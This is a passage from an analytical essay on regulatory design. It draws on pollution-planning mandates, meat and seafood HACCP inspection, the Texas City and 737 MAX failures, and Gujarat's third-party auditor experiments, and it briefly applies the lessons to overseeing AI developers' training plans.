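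In a plain before-and-after comparison, the programmes would have appeared to cause a fall of 31 per cent. Because states started their programmes on different dates, Bui and Kapon could separate the programmes' effect from changes that affected every factory, and their estimate is much lower. As a check, they repeated the analysis as if each programme had begun a year or more earlier, and the effect disappeared, as it should. The study's weakness is that most factories have little or no reliable data from before their programme began, because such data start only in 1988 and 61 per cent of the factories were in states that had a programme by 1989.

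Evidence on individual projects makes it more plausible that planning can reduce pollution. *The Impact of Pollution Prevention on Toxic Environmental Releases*, by Ranson, Cox and colleagues, examined 334,000 projects that factories had reported to the EPA. It compared each chemical a project targeted with other chemicals at the same factory, and with the same chemical at other factories in the industry. The average project cut releases of the targeted chemical by 9 to 16 per cent in the year the factory carried it out. Changing raw materials had a large effect, while better inventory control had no detectable effect. This difference matters for interpreting the Massachusetts survey in which most facilities reported carrying out some of their planned projects, because a facility could truthfully report this whether it had replaced a solvent or only improved its inventory control.

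Process mandates should be compared with how other kinds of regulation perform in practice, not with an ideal alternative. When the EPA set technology standards for toxic air pollution, factories in three of the four industries covered by *Retrospective Analyses Are Hard* achieved little or no extra reduction.

### Did the releases really fall?

All these studies use figures that the factories reported themselves. A factory has to report a chemical only if it uses more than a threshold amount, and most people who add up the data count an unreported chemical as zero release.

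Stavins and Miller give the example of a facility that reports releasing 500 pounds each of two chemicals in 1992. The next year it reports 495 pounds of one and nothing for the other, because its use of the second chemical fell below the reporting threshold. Its reported releases have dropped by about half, from 1,000 pounds to 495. If it still releases the second chemical at the old rate, the actual total is 995 pounds, or 970 if releases of that chemical fell by the average of 5 per cent a year.

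Researchers can estimate how often this happens in Massachusetts, because facilities there also report how much of each chemical they use and can explain on the form why they stopped reporting one. About a third of those that stop give a reason. Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know?*, used these answers to predict the reasons of the rest, and found that up to 40 per cent of the state's reported decline could come from chemicals dropping below the threshold. Sorting facilities into four groups by their releases could put them in the wrong group up to 45 per cent of the time.

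The 40 per cent is an upper bound, and a facility that drops below a threshold has usually reduced its use a little. It also doesn't mean that 40 per cent of the benefit found in the 14 states was imaginary, because thresholds apply to plants with and without planning laws. They would distort the comparison only if the laws gave plants more reason to get below them. This could well happen, since a plant below a threshold may avoid work that the laws require. The National Academy committee cites research on chemical accident rules in which some small firms moved hazardous chemicals off-site to stay below the limit for regulation. Some of the chemicals ended up in unsafe storage, which increased the danger even though the firms' paperwork improved.

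Bui and Kapon's most useful result for anyone designing an outcome measure is that reported releases were about 22 per cent higher where states charged plants a fee to file their reports, and about 23 per cent lower where states fined plants for not reporting. Almost all of both effects came from chemicals also regulated under the Clean Air Act. For other chemicals, neither fees nor fines made a detectable difference, although technical advice reduced releases by about 20 per cent.

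Bui and Kapon suggest that regulators can more easily verify releases of the Clean Air Act chemicals. That would explain the rise under filing fees, because the fee depended partly on what a plant reported and gave state officials another occasion to check the form. Plants that expected scrutiny may have begun reporting pollution they had already been emitting. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, an earlier paper from the same research, also concluded that closer monitoring could raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators could check them.

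If this is right, attaching a penalty to a measured outcome works only to the extent that someone outside the firm can check the measurement. A worsening figure may also be good news, if it means firms have started reporting truthfully. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Bui and Kapon didn't observe anyone verifying a report, and the Clean Air Act chemicals differ from the rest in other ways. For example, factories already had to control them with prescribed technology. But it is hard to think of another reason why a fine for not reporting would affect one group of chemicals and not the other.

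A target by itself seems to do little. Eleven states set goals of cutting statewide toxic releases by 30 to 80 per cent, with no penalty for missing them. Total reported releases in those states rose by an estimated 16.5 per cent after the programmes began. Bui and Kapon found this rise hard to explain and suspect that the overlap with the Clean Air Act and the small number of states distorted the estimate. Even when they excluded the Clean Air Act chemicals, they found no significant fall in releases after each state's deadline.

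### When an industry regulates itself

The American chemical industry is a less encouraging case. After a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the industry's trade association created Responsible Care, a set of management practices covering pollution, plant safety and relations with neighbours. Members had to adopt them to stay in the association, but in its first decade the programme had no outside verification, and the association didn't expel companies for neglecting it.

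*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), by Andrew King and Michael Lenox, used toxic release data from 1987 to 1996 to compare members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, with other chemical companies. It found no sign that joining made companies improve faster, and some evidence that members improved more slowly than non-members. Companies that polluted more than others in the same type of business were also more likely to join. King and Lenox concluded that a scheme without penalties attracts firms that are more interested in the reputation it gives them than in meeting its requirements.

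Later research by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger also found that membership in Responsible Care was associated with more pollution, once they weighted chemicals by toxicity. But in a separate study they found that member plants had considerably fewer accidents than comparable plants. An accident is expensive for the company that has it, while routine emissions mostly harm the public, so companies may have taken seriously the part of the programme that served them. Whether Responsible Care looked like a success therefore depended on whether researchers measured pollution or accidents.

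Other voluntary schemes show equally mixed results. Metal finishers in one programme had made real improvements since 1992, but Coglianese and Nash note that many of these came before the programme began in 1998. Car makers required their suppliers to adopt environmental management systems. In a survey of 3,200 manufacturing facilities, those under such a mandate reported more progress than others on energy, recycling and spills, but not in other areas. Coglianese and Nash describe the effects of management-based strategies as ranging "from clearly positive to marginal to nonexistent". They conclude that these strategies deserve a place in environmental policy, but that their results are too small and unreliable for them to be its main tool.

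### Counting bacteria

Results should be easier to measure in food safety, because people who fall ill go to the doctor and laboratories identify the germ. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) began counting laboratory-confirmed infections in selected parts of the country in 1996, the year the USDA issued its HACCP rule for meat and poultry. The CDC estimated that by 2004, infections with the dangerous O157 strain of *E. coli* had fallen by 42 per cent from their 1996 to 1998 average, infections with *Campylobacter*, which is common in poultry, by 31 per cent, and *Salmonella* infections by only 8 per cent.

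These figures are consistent with HACCP having helped, but they don't prove it. The rule applied nationwide, so there were no states without it to compare against. Infections with *E. coli* O157 fell sharply in 2003, after a series of recalls had led the USDA to order beef plants to reassess their plans for that strain. People also catch *Salmonella* from eggs, vegetables and pet reptiles, which meat plants don't control. Illness is the harm people care about, but illness rates are only a rough measure of a meat rule's effect and can't be used to judge a single plant.

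The USDA therefore added a measurement closer to the plant. Slaughterhouses had to test carcasses for ordinary *E. coli*, a sign of faecal contamination, and use the results to check their own process. Government staff tested raw products for *Salmonella*. The USDA based its *Salmonella* limits on national surveys of contamination before the rule, and the limit for ground beef was 7.5 per cent of samples. Inspectors took 53 samples from a grinding plant, and the plant passed if no more than five were positive. After one failure it had to take corrective action, and after a second it had to reassess its HACCP plan. A third failure in a row counted as failure to maintain an adequate plan, and the USDA would withdraw its inspectors. American plants can't legally sell meat without inspection, so this would close the business.

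The three chances were meant to protect plants from bad luck. If samples are independent, a plant whose true contamination rate is exactly 7.5 per cent has about an 80 per cent chance of passing a set of 53, and a less than 1 per cent chance of failing three sets in a row. But the extra chances also make it easier for worse plants to pass. A plant with double the permitted rate has about a 17 per cent chance of passing any given set, and about a 44 per cent chance of passing at least one of three.

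This arrangement dealt with the main weakness of a process mandate, because inspectors no longer had to judge a plan's quality from the documents. The plant could write whatever plan it liked, but if the meat kept failing, the law presumed the plan was inadequate.

The arrangement lasted until it was challenged by Supreme Beef Processors, a Texas company that supplied ground beef for school lunches. The company failed its first set of tests with 47 per cent of samples positive and its second with about 21 per cent. It sued when it failed a third time and the USDA moved to withdraw inspectors. In December 2001 a federal appeals court ruled in its favour. The statute allowed the USDA to act against meat prepared in insanitary conditions that could make it harmful. But Supreme Beef bought its beef from slaughterhouses, and the bacteria could have arrived with the meat, so a failed test didn't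 prove that conditions in the grinding plant were insanitary. The USDA also accepted that *Salmonella* didn't by itself make raw beef unlawful to sell, because ordinary cooking kills it.

The court's reading of the statute is defensible, but its view of safety is narrower than it needs to be. A grinder can choose its suppliers and test what they deliver, and a limit on the final product gives it a reason to do both. Still, the court identified a real difficulty with outcome measures, which is that a result usually has several causes, and a firm will object, sometimes fairly, that it is being punished for what somebody else did. If legislators want a firm to answer for a result regardless of the cause, they have to write that into the law.

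The USDA kept testing after the ruling, but it could no longer close a plant just for failing the tests. The share of its chicken samples with *Salmonella* rose from about 9 per cent in 2000 to about 16 per cent in 2005. The department then announced it would publish the names of plants with poor results, and by 2008 the share had fallen to about 7 per cent. The USDA didn't choose plants at random, so these figures are a rough guide to the industry. Still, without the tests nobody would have known that control was slipping, and the plants' HACCP records would have looked much the same throughout.

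Even this measure can stop tracking the harm. By 2021 the USDA had acknowledged that contamination of poultry had fallen without a matching fall in *Salmonella* illness. Its tests recorded only whether the bacteria were present, so a trace of a mild strain counted the same as a large amount of a dangerous one.

### Harms too rare to count

Explosions at refineries and drilling rigs are too rare to reveal a trend in the way that meat samples can. Suppose an industry has 150 plants, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe in any year. It should expect about three catastrophes in 20 years. If a new law halves the risk, the expected number drops to 1.5, but there is still a 19 per cent chance of three or more, which would make the law look useless. If the law does nothing at all, there is a 20 per cent chance of no more than one catastrophe, which would make it look like a triumph. A company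 with five such plants would expect one catastrophe in 200 years, so its clean record says almost nothing about how safe it is. (Developers of a young technology, such as advanced AI, have even less history to go on.)

The National Academy committee examined this problem for pipelines and offshore oil and gas, at the request of the American pipeline regulator. It concluded that rules requiring safety management systems should reduce the probability of a disaster, "even if that reduction may not be provable empirically". The reduction is hard to prove because disasters are rare, and also because most firms had some kind of management system before the law required one. The law's benefit is only what it added to those systems, and nobody recorded what they were like beforehand. Many offshore drilling contractors work in several countries, and a firm based in Britain may have had to run such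 a system for years before American law required one.

Britain began requiring offshore operators to write a detailed "safety case" after the Piper Alpha platform fire killed 167 people in 1988. Norway's system is older, and the United States made safety management compulsory offshore after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon explosion. Yet *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement* says it is too early to tell from the evidence how well this kind of regulation controls the risks of offshore drilling.

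Smaller accidents are common enough to study. Coglianese and Nash describe Paul Kleindorfer's analysis of nearly 2,000 accidents at more than 15,000 American chemical facilities, which showed that economic, regulatory and community pressures all affect accident rates. A regulator who collects data from a whole industry can therefore see patterns that no single company could. But disasters often have different causes from smaller accidents, and when they do, this data doesn't help with them.

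### Texas City

BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, had an outcome measure that was improving. In 2004 the refinery's rate of recorded injuries was the lowest in its history and about a third of the average for American refineries. On 23 March 2005, operators restarting a unit after maintenance overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid overflowed through a vent stack and formed a vapour cloud, which exploded near trailers where contractors were working. The explosion killed 15 people and injured about 180.

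The US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates industrial accidents, concluded in 2007 that BP had relied on its injury rate as a sign of safety even though the rate did not accurately reflect the risk of an explosion. Most recorded injuries come from falls, cuts and strained backs. A refinery can reduce them with better ladders and gloves while its pipes corrode and its alarms stop working. A good injury rate can even make an explosion more likely, because preventing injuries and preventing explosions require the same money and attention, and managers who see a good rate may think they have done enough.

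The refinery was also subject to a process mandate. Since 1992 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration had required plants with dangerous chemicals to analyse their hazards, write procedures to control them and make sure that staff followed the procedures. The Board found that staff at Texas City habitually ticked off requirements that nobody had met. The start-up procedure called for a check of the unit's alarms. Technicians had started the check when a supervisor told them there was no time to finish it. The supervisor then initialled the form to show that the check was complete. One of the alarms that should have warned of the rising liquid failed to sound.

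The injury rate does not fully explain the disaster, because better information was available to anyone at BP who wanted it. Accidents at the site had killed three workers in 2004, and a consultants' survey finished weeks before the explosion found that many employees feared a catastrophe. The Board also criticised years of cuts to spending on maintenance and training. Managers could still cite a respectable injury rate despite these problems.

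The National Academy committee calls the general error the "streetlight effect", after the drunk who looks for lost keys under a lamp because the light is better there. Regulators are similarly tempted to measure injuries because they are frequent, easy to define and already on file.

### Substitutes for a disaster

Near misses are events that could have ended in disaster but didn't, such as a leak that didn't ignite. They happen often enough to be measured, and they come from the same equipment and habits as actual disasters. At Texas City, most of the tower's start-ups over the previous five years had been near misses, with abnormally high pressure or liquid levels, but BP hadn't investigated them as such. The American offshore regulator has since set up a confidential system for reporting near misses, run by a separate statistics bureau so that workers have less to fear from using it.

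A count of near misses depends on how many people report them, as well as on how many occur. Suppose an industry has 400 near misses in a year and workers report 20 per cent of them, or 80. A few years later it has only 200, but workers have come to trust the system and report 60 per cent, or 120. Near misses have halved, but the reported count has risen by half. If the regulator punishes firms for high counts, the quickest way for a firm to lower its count is to discourage workers from reporting. Similarly, when factories reported more pollution in states that charged filing fees, the higher figures could have reflected more pollution or more complete reporting.

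For this reason the National Academy committee thinks near misses may be too loosely connected to major disasters to serve as legal limits, but recommends that regulators and industry collect and analyse them together. It also suggests watching several measures besides those in the rules, since these may reveal that a firm has manipulated one of its numbers. After Texas City, the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade body, drew up a similar standard. It has companies count four kinds of event, in descending order of severity: serious leaks, smaller leaks, activations of safety devices, and lapses such as overdue inspections. Serious leaks are hard to hide but rare, and a company can define the more common lapses to suit itself.

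Testing safety equipment avoids some of these problems. An inspector can watch whether a valve closes in time, and a year of tests across an industry gives a failure rate for devices that might be needed in a disaster only once in decades. But records can contain false entries, like the one at Texas City, and the test may be easier than the emergency. The Deepwater Horizon's blowout preventer, a stack of valves and blades on the seabed meant to seal the well, passed its routine tests in the weeks before the explosion. Those tests showed that the parts moved and held pressure. In the accident, the force of the escaping oil and gas bent the drill pipe out of line, and the blades couldn't cut it cleanly.

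Unlike valve tests, drills test people and equipment together. They can show that the night shift doesn't know where the shut-off is, or that the radio doesn't reach the far end of the site. But a drill announced in advance shows the crew at its best, and any drill tests only the response to an accident somebody has imagined. On Piper Alpha, the emergency plan was for the crew to gather in the accommodation block and leave by helicopter, but smoke kept helicopters from landing. About eighty men died in the block, many of them waiting for instructions. Most survivors had ignored the plan and gone into the sea.

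## How much must the regulator know?

When disasters are too rare to count, the regulator has to judge the safety plan itself, which takes more skill than enforcing a fixed rule. An inspector can check a required oven temperature with a thermometer. But if the rule requires a plant to control every hazard that is reasonably likely to occur, the inspector has to know which hazards are likely in that plant and whether the chosen controls would stop them. Without that knowledge, the inspector won't notice when the plan leaves out a hazard.

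Coglianese and Lazer argue that how much a regulator must know depends on whether acting on a safety plan saves the firm money. If it does, the regulator may only need to check that the firm made an effort, for example by hiring trained people and studying the causes of its hazards. If acting on the plan costs the firm money, the regulator needs access to the data behind the plan, staff who can tell whether the plan follows from the data, and a way to see whether the firm carries out the plan.

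### Fish: one visit a year

The FDA's yearly visits to fish processors were an improvement, since before HACCP it had visited about once every four years. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the new programme in *Federal Oversight of Seafood Does Not Sufficiently Protect Consumers* (2001). The product line chosen for inspection was idle about half the time. Under the FDA's manual, inspectors were supposed to come back when this happened, but in the three districts that produced the most seafood they generally didn't, because the districts lacked the staff.

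Inspectors still found many problems by reading the paperwork. Of 2,470 inspected products that needed a HACCP plan in 1999, 542 had none, and inspectors found serious deficiencies in the plans for 1,080 of the other 1,928. Some plans left out a hazard that the FDA considered serious. Forty per cent of plans for cooked, ready-to-eat seafood lacked adequate limits for time and temperature. The inspectors knew what a plan should contain because the FDA had trained them in HACCP and published a guide to the hazards of different species. The agency called its grading strict, and the share of firms with a complete plan rose from 31 per cent in 1998 to 44 per cent in 1999.

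But the guide itself had a gap. In 1998 and 1999, the FDA tested 18 samples of imported shark and swordfish for methylmercury, which can damage the nervous system, and half reached or exceeded the agency's action level. The FDA advised pregnant women not to eat either fish. Yet it told processors and inspectors not to treat methylmercury as a likely hazard, because most commercial species contain very little and people seldom eat the expensive ones that contain more. That view of the risk may be defensible, but it meant that a swordfish processor with no mercury controls was following official advice, and more frequent inspections wouldn't have changed its plan.

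In a 2004 follow-up, GAO found some improvement in the FDA's oversight of imported seafood, including inspections of more foreign firms. GAO also discussed the option of supplementing FDA staff with third-party inspectors.

### Meat: an inspector every day

The USDA visited plants often, with about 7,500 inspectors for about 5,000 plants. Some 4,100 of them oversaw HACCP, and the rest examined carcasses. But according to GAO's *Meat and Poultry* (2002), the department didn't expect inspectors to judge whether a plan was scientifically sound, because they lacked the expertise. An inspector could confirm that workers took the temperature readings the plan called for without being able to tell whether the plan set the right temperature.

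Inspectors recorded no HACCP violations in 55 per cent of the plants in the 2001 fiscal year. This surprised officials at the department, one of whom said that there are no perfect plants. The department's reviewers had checked random samples of plants in several districts. In three of those districts, inspectors at about 91 per cent of the sampled plants had failed to write up deficiencies in basic requirements, such as the evidence supporting the hazard analysis.

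Specialist teams then examined in depth 47 plants that the USDA had picked because it suspected serious problems, so they were probably worse than average. The teams found significant violations in 44 plants and incomplete hazard analyses in 42. One slaughterhouse had correctly identified a biological hazard in arriving animals, but had listed the department's own inspectors as its means of controlling it. Fifteen plants had left the bacterium that prompted the review off their list of likely hazards. At 10 plants where the teams found that staff weren't carrying out the plan properly, the resident inspectors had recorded no violations during the previous year.

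FDA inspectors who visited once a year found serious faults in more than half of the plans they read, while USDA inspectors who visited every day recorded nothing wrong in more than half of their plants. The industries and the records differ, but the contrast is hard to explain if the number of visits matters most.

The inspectors' instructions may have caused some of the trouble. Paul Johnson, who led their union, said in a statement published by the advocacy group Public Citizen that inspectors had repeatedly asked for training in how to judge plans. He said the department replied that evaluating plans "is not the government's role". A union has its own reasons to blame management, but GAO also found that inspectors were uncertain about their authority.

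The department began to train specialists, called consumer safety officers, in microbiology, statistics and the design of HACCP plans. In one district, the officers reviewed 59 plants, suspended 3, threatened 17 with enforcement and told 24 to reassess their plans. But the department had only 32 of these officers in May 2002, and an official estimated that it might need 500. The office in Alameda, California, had two for more than 500 plants and expected the reviews to take at least four years. At that pace, the 32 officers would have needed two and a half years or more to read every plan in the country once. Coglianese and Lazer warn that with a backlog like this, plants may be stuck with old plans until somebody can review new ones, or may change their plans and operate for years without a review.

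Test results helped the department use its few experts well. The specialist teams examined 47 plants, 31 of them because they had failed two sets of *Salmonella* tests in a row. Inspectors who couldn't judge a plan could still take the samples that showed which plans needed an expert. The FDA had no comparable figures for seafood. *Salmonella* also became 10 to 60 per cent less common in meat after HACCP began, depending on the product. HACCP may not have caused the fall, but the fall counts against the idea that the programme was useless without expert inspectors.

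### More visits, or better-aimed ones?

Regulators without test results need another way to choose where to send inspectors. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) studied this choice with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. The regulator had too few qualified inspectors to visit plants as often as the rules required, so its staff decided which plants to visit.

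*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a summary from J-PAL, the research centre behind the project, describes how researchers randomly assigned 481 of 960 heavily polluting plants to receive extra inspections. Each of the 481 got at least one visit in the first quarter and had a 66 per cent chance of another in each later quarter, or about three assigned visits a year. The regulator's own teams, each with an engineer and a scientist, made the visits but had no say in which plants received them. The other 479 plants carried on as before.

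The number of inspections more than doubled, but compliance rose only slightly. Duflo and colleagues suspect that most of the extra visits went to the wrong plants, because random inspections found fewer extreme violators than inspections of plants staff had chosen. When staff decided where to go, they visited half the plants less than once a year but might make ten visits to a plant they expected to be among the dirtiest.

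Suppose 10 plants out of 100 pollute so heavily that the regulator would consider closing them. Ten random visits will reach one such plant on average. If the staff's hunches lead them to three in ten visits, they do three times as well as chance, although they are still wrong most of the time. The Gujarat results have a similar pattern. Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections chosen by staff cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, and yet they call the regulator's information poor and conclude that better monitoring would cut emissions further. (The threefold figure comes from a model fitted to the experiment, so it is less certain than the finding that extra visits achieved little.)

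A legislature that prescribes a number of visits to guarantee diligence may therefore get many visits to clean plants. The usual argument for a fixed schedule is that officials may use their discretion for their own ends, such as sparing a friend. In Gujarat, the staff's knowledge was worth more than the protection a schedule gave against such abuse, but this may not hold where officials know less or are more corrupt. Gujarat's inspectors also had an easier job than inspectors under a process mandate, because they enforced limits on pollution, which they could measure. Under a process mandate, inspectors need expertise both to choose which plant to visit and to judge its plan.

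### When the manufacturer does the checking

A regulator that is short of experts can also borrow the firm's. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve an airliner's design before airlines can use it, and has long relied on manufacturers' employees for part of the work. Under its Organization Designation Authorization programme, it let Boeing employees decide on its behalf whether parts of the 737 MAX met the rules. By late 2016 they were responsible for 79 of the aircraft's 87 certification plans. Aircraft certification is not a pure process mandate, since it involves many technical standards, but the FAA still had to decide which parts of a firm's safety analysis to trust.

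The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, in a different position, which affected its handling. Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically, to make the MAX handle like the older models. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from a single sensor on each plane triggered MCAS, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

A panel with members from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities reviewed how the FAA had approved the 737 MAX's flight controls. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (Joint Authorities Technical Review, 2019) recounts that Boeing originally designed MCAS for sharp turns at high speed, when it was relatively benign, and then adapted it for low speeds, which made it much more aggressive. In Boeing's safety analysis, MCAS could move the horizontal tail by 0.6 degrees, but the final version could move it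 by 2.5 degrees, and do so again after the pilots corrected it.

Boeing's description of MCAS, the 737 MAX's anti-stall system, did not give the FAA full details of when the system would activate or how powerful it was, according to AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval*. Shepardson and Freed's *FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet anti-stall system* (2019) reported that the certification documents also did not evaluate MCAS as a complete function. The international review panel concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, and was too little involved, to assess the certification work that Boeing proposed to do, according to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019). To delegate safely, the FAA had to know which parts of the aircraft were dangerous, and it relied on Boeing for that information.

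Better engineers at the FAA might not have been enough, because they couldn't have evaluated a change they hadn't heard about. In a fact sheet on a reform bill, the House Transportation Committee (2020) accused Boeing of concealing information. But an FAA engineer who had followed the design closely would have been more likely to ask what had changed. The panel suspected that poor communication had contributed, and recommended asking whether the delegation programme could be made less bureaucratic to avoid stifling necessary conversations. If the panel was right, some of the procedures meant to control delegation may have kept the FAA from learning what it needed to know.

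According to AVweb's *Review Panel*, the panel found that the FAA had delegated too much. Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew. The FAA must review the assumptions about pilots' behaviour behind a critical design feature before delegating the decision on it. It also approves each employee who acts on its behalf, and managers who interfere with their work face penalties. For the redesigned MCAS, the agency brought in a separate team of experts in safety, aircraft systems and flight testing, whose work appears in the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022).

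The 2020 reforms kept delegation and did not solve the problem of paperwork. In January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of a nearly new MAX in flight because of a fault in how Boeing had built the aircraft. The reforms had barely covered manufacturing. The FAA's administrator, Mike Whitaker, told Congress that the agency had focused too much on auditing paperwork and too little on inspections. The FAA placed more inspectors in Boeing's factories.

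### Approve the plan first, or inspect later?

Canadian regulators approved fish processors' HACCP plans before firms could use them, whereas the FDA read plans when its inspectors visited. Coglianese and Lazer attribute this difference to the Canadian agency's better funding. They give several reasons for a regulator to get involved early if it can afford to. When it is unclear what a good plan looks like, the firm and the regulator can settle that before the firm carries the plan out. Firms may find it harder to hide data or treat planning as a formality. A regulator that has read many plans can also share what it has learned, as a free consultant would. The main drawback is that approval adds to the regulator's workload, because it still has to inspect the firm afterwards.

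Approval can also go out of date. The FAA approved the MAX in advance, but the system it approved was more powerful than the one described in Boeing's safety analysis. A law that relies on advance approval must therefore specify which changes need another review. If every change does, the regulator will face a backlog like the USDA's. If the firm decides which changes matter, the regulator will again depend on the firm's judgement.

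A regulator could read every leading AI developer's plan for overseeing training before the training starts, because there are few such developers, but it would have to hire people able to judge the plans. Developers also sometimes change their methods partway through training. As a compromise, the regulator could approve in advance the commitments that should stay fixed, such as who can halt training and on what evidence, and inspect the rest during training.

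### How detailed should the rule be?

Inspectors struggle to enforce vague rules consistently. Coglianese and Lazer note that when a law requires an "appropriate" procedure, neither the firm nor the inspector may know what qualifies, and a friendly inspector can interpret the ambiguity in the firm's favour. Under the USDA's rules, repeated violations were a sign that a plant's HACCP system was inadequate, but the department never clearly defined what counted as a repeat. When GAO reviewed 1,180 violation records from 16 plants, it found that one inspector had recorded faecal contamination twice, five days apart, without linking the two. Better definitions would help only partly, because every plant has its own plan and the violations don't fit neatly into standard categories.

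A detailed rule is easier to enforce. The EPA's rule on chemical accidents lists eight subjects that a plant's operating instructions must cover, including start-up, emergency shutdown and equipment inspections, and requires refresher training at least every three years. An inspector who knows no chemistry can check all of this but can't tell whether the instructions for an emergency shutdown would work. If the EPA prescribed the instructions themselves, it would lose the flexibility that was the reason for choosing a process mandate.

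Firms can also follow a detailed rule correctly and miss its purpose. When a manufacturer modifies an existing aircraft, it has to reassess only the parts it changes and the parts those changes affect. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the MAX's certification had followed this rule, and that the rule worked for separate changes but didn't adequately address their combined effect or how pilots would cope.

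Boeing and the FAA suggested that the 737 MAX had complied with the regulations. In *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the House Transportation Committee took this as clear evidence of a fundamentally flawed system, since two compliant planes had crashed in less than five months. But the committee also stated in a fact sheet that an FAA requirement ruled out relying on a single sensor. If so, at least one detailed rule was good, but nobody enforced it.

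Non-binding guidance, such as the FDA's for seafood, is meant to combine the advantages of general and detailed rules, but its advice on methylmercury shows that processors and inspectors can both repeat a mistake in the guidance. A more expert staff would ease the dilemma because they can apply a general rule to a particular case. One meat plant had failed two sets of *Salmonella* tests and still hadn't listed *Salmonella* as a likely hazard. The specialists who reviewed it didn't need a more detailed rule to call the omission "egregious".

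### Does expertise bring capture?

People who can judge an industry's safety plans often learned to do so by working in that industry. They may hope to go back, or may share its views about which risks deserve attention. Critics worry that hiring them leads to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. If the critics are right, a legislature might do better with simple rules and inspectors who have no ties to the firms.

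The MAX is weaker evidence for this view than it seems. The House Transportation Committee attributed the FAA's "grossly insufficient oversight" to capture. Its report is the work of the committee's Democratic staff, but the international panel also found undue pressure on the Boeing employees who were doing the FAA's checking. Those employees' conflict of interest came from working for Boeing, not from what they knew. The FAA's own staff knew too little about MCAS. A regulator in that position has to accept the firm's account of its own product, which may do as much harm as capture. Inspectors with no expertise can also still be too friendly with a plant's managers.

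It also matters which part of the industry the experts come from. Coglianese and Lazer suggest that experts from the food trade as a whole could help the FDA identify control points, because the trade has a shared reputation to protect. Seafood already had something similar, a consortium of universities, government and industry that designed the standard HACCP course and taught it to both inspectors and processors. Using experts from the whole trade should help against a careless firm, but it is less reassuring when the whole industry would prefer not to list a hazard that is expensive to control.

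A regulator could also bring in experts who have no stake in the decision. The FAA members of the panel on the MAX had not worked on its certification, and most of the other members came from foreign authorities. But the panel met only after two crashes, and a regulator would need such experts while the design could still change. Coglianese and Lazer also mention inspection committees with union or community representatives. These representatives don't depend on the firm's approval as a hired auditor does, but they may need technical help to understand the answers they get.

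This doesn't prove that capture is rare, and the evidence here is largely one disaster and some reasonable arguments. The damage from knowing too little is better documented. Many people who understand how to train advanced AI models work for the developers or used to, so a regulator that refused to hire them might resemble the USDA's meat inspectors, able to confirm that a check had taken place but not that it could have found a problem.

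## Who should check the work, and who should pay the checker?

A regulator that can't hire enough experts can make firms pay for the checking. The law requires each firm to hire a third-party auditor, a private checker from outside both the firm and the regulator, and the regulator reads the auditor's report. Investors rely on this arrangement for company accounts, and some governments use it for pollution. Its weakness is that the auditor's income depends on the firm it judges. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) write in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that the audited party hires the auditor directly in every audit market they know of.

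They tested an alternative in Gujarat, with the same pollution regulator that took part in the inspection experiment.

### Audits that cost less than the measurements

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat required plants likely to pollute heavily to submit a yearly audit, because inspections weren't enforcing the pollution limits. Each plant hires an auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the air and wastewater, and reports to the plant and the regulator.

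The court foresaw that auditors might cheat. It required each four-person audit team to have relevant degrees and to renew its certificate every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and an audit firm could keep the same client for only three years in a row. An auditor that filed an inaccurate report could lose its certificate, and its reports for other plants would become void. A plant that filed no audit could lose its water and electricity.

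Prices suggested that the safeguards weren't working. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. Plants reported paying 24,000 on average, and both auditors and plants said a plant could get a report for 10,000 to 15,000 (roughly $200 to $300). Auditors charging those prices can't have been taking all the readings.

The safeguards covered auditors' qualifications, workloads and punishments, but nobody routinely repeated their measurements. An auditor could lose its certificate only if somebody discovered a false report. The three-year limit didn't help much either, because an auditor known for lenient reports could easily find another client. The regulator thought the reports too inaccurate for enforcement and gave them only a token review. Industry then went to court to have the audits abolished, arguing that the regulator never followed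 them up, but it lost.

### What the experiment changed

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. Half of them, chosen at random, came under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings without notice, usually within a couple of weeks. Such an independent repeat is called a back-check.
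- In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on how closely its readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed the same.

A 20 per cent chance of a back-check on each reading becomes a much larger risk for an auditor who invents several. If the selections are independent, there is an 89 per cent chance that a college will repeat at least one of ten invented readings.

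Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at plants under the ordinary system, without warning the auditors that they might. They found that 29 per cent of audit readings there falsely showed compliance. The pattern was clearest for airborne particles, which had a limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors placed 73 per cent of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, and only 7 per cent above it. The colleges found 19 per cent in that band and 59 per cent above the limit. Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors had reported, probably because writing down a figure just under the limit cost less than taking a measurement.

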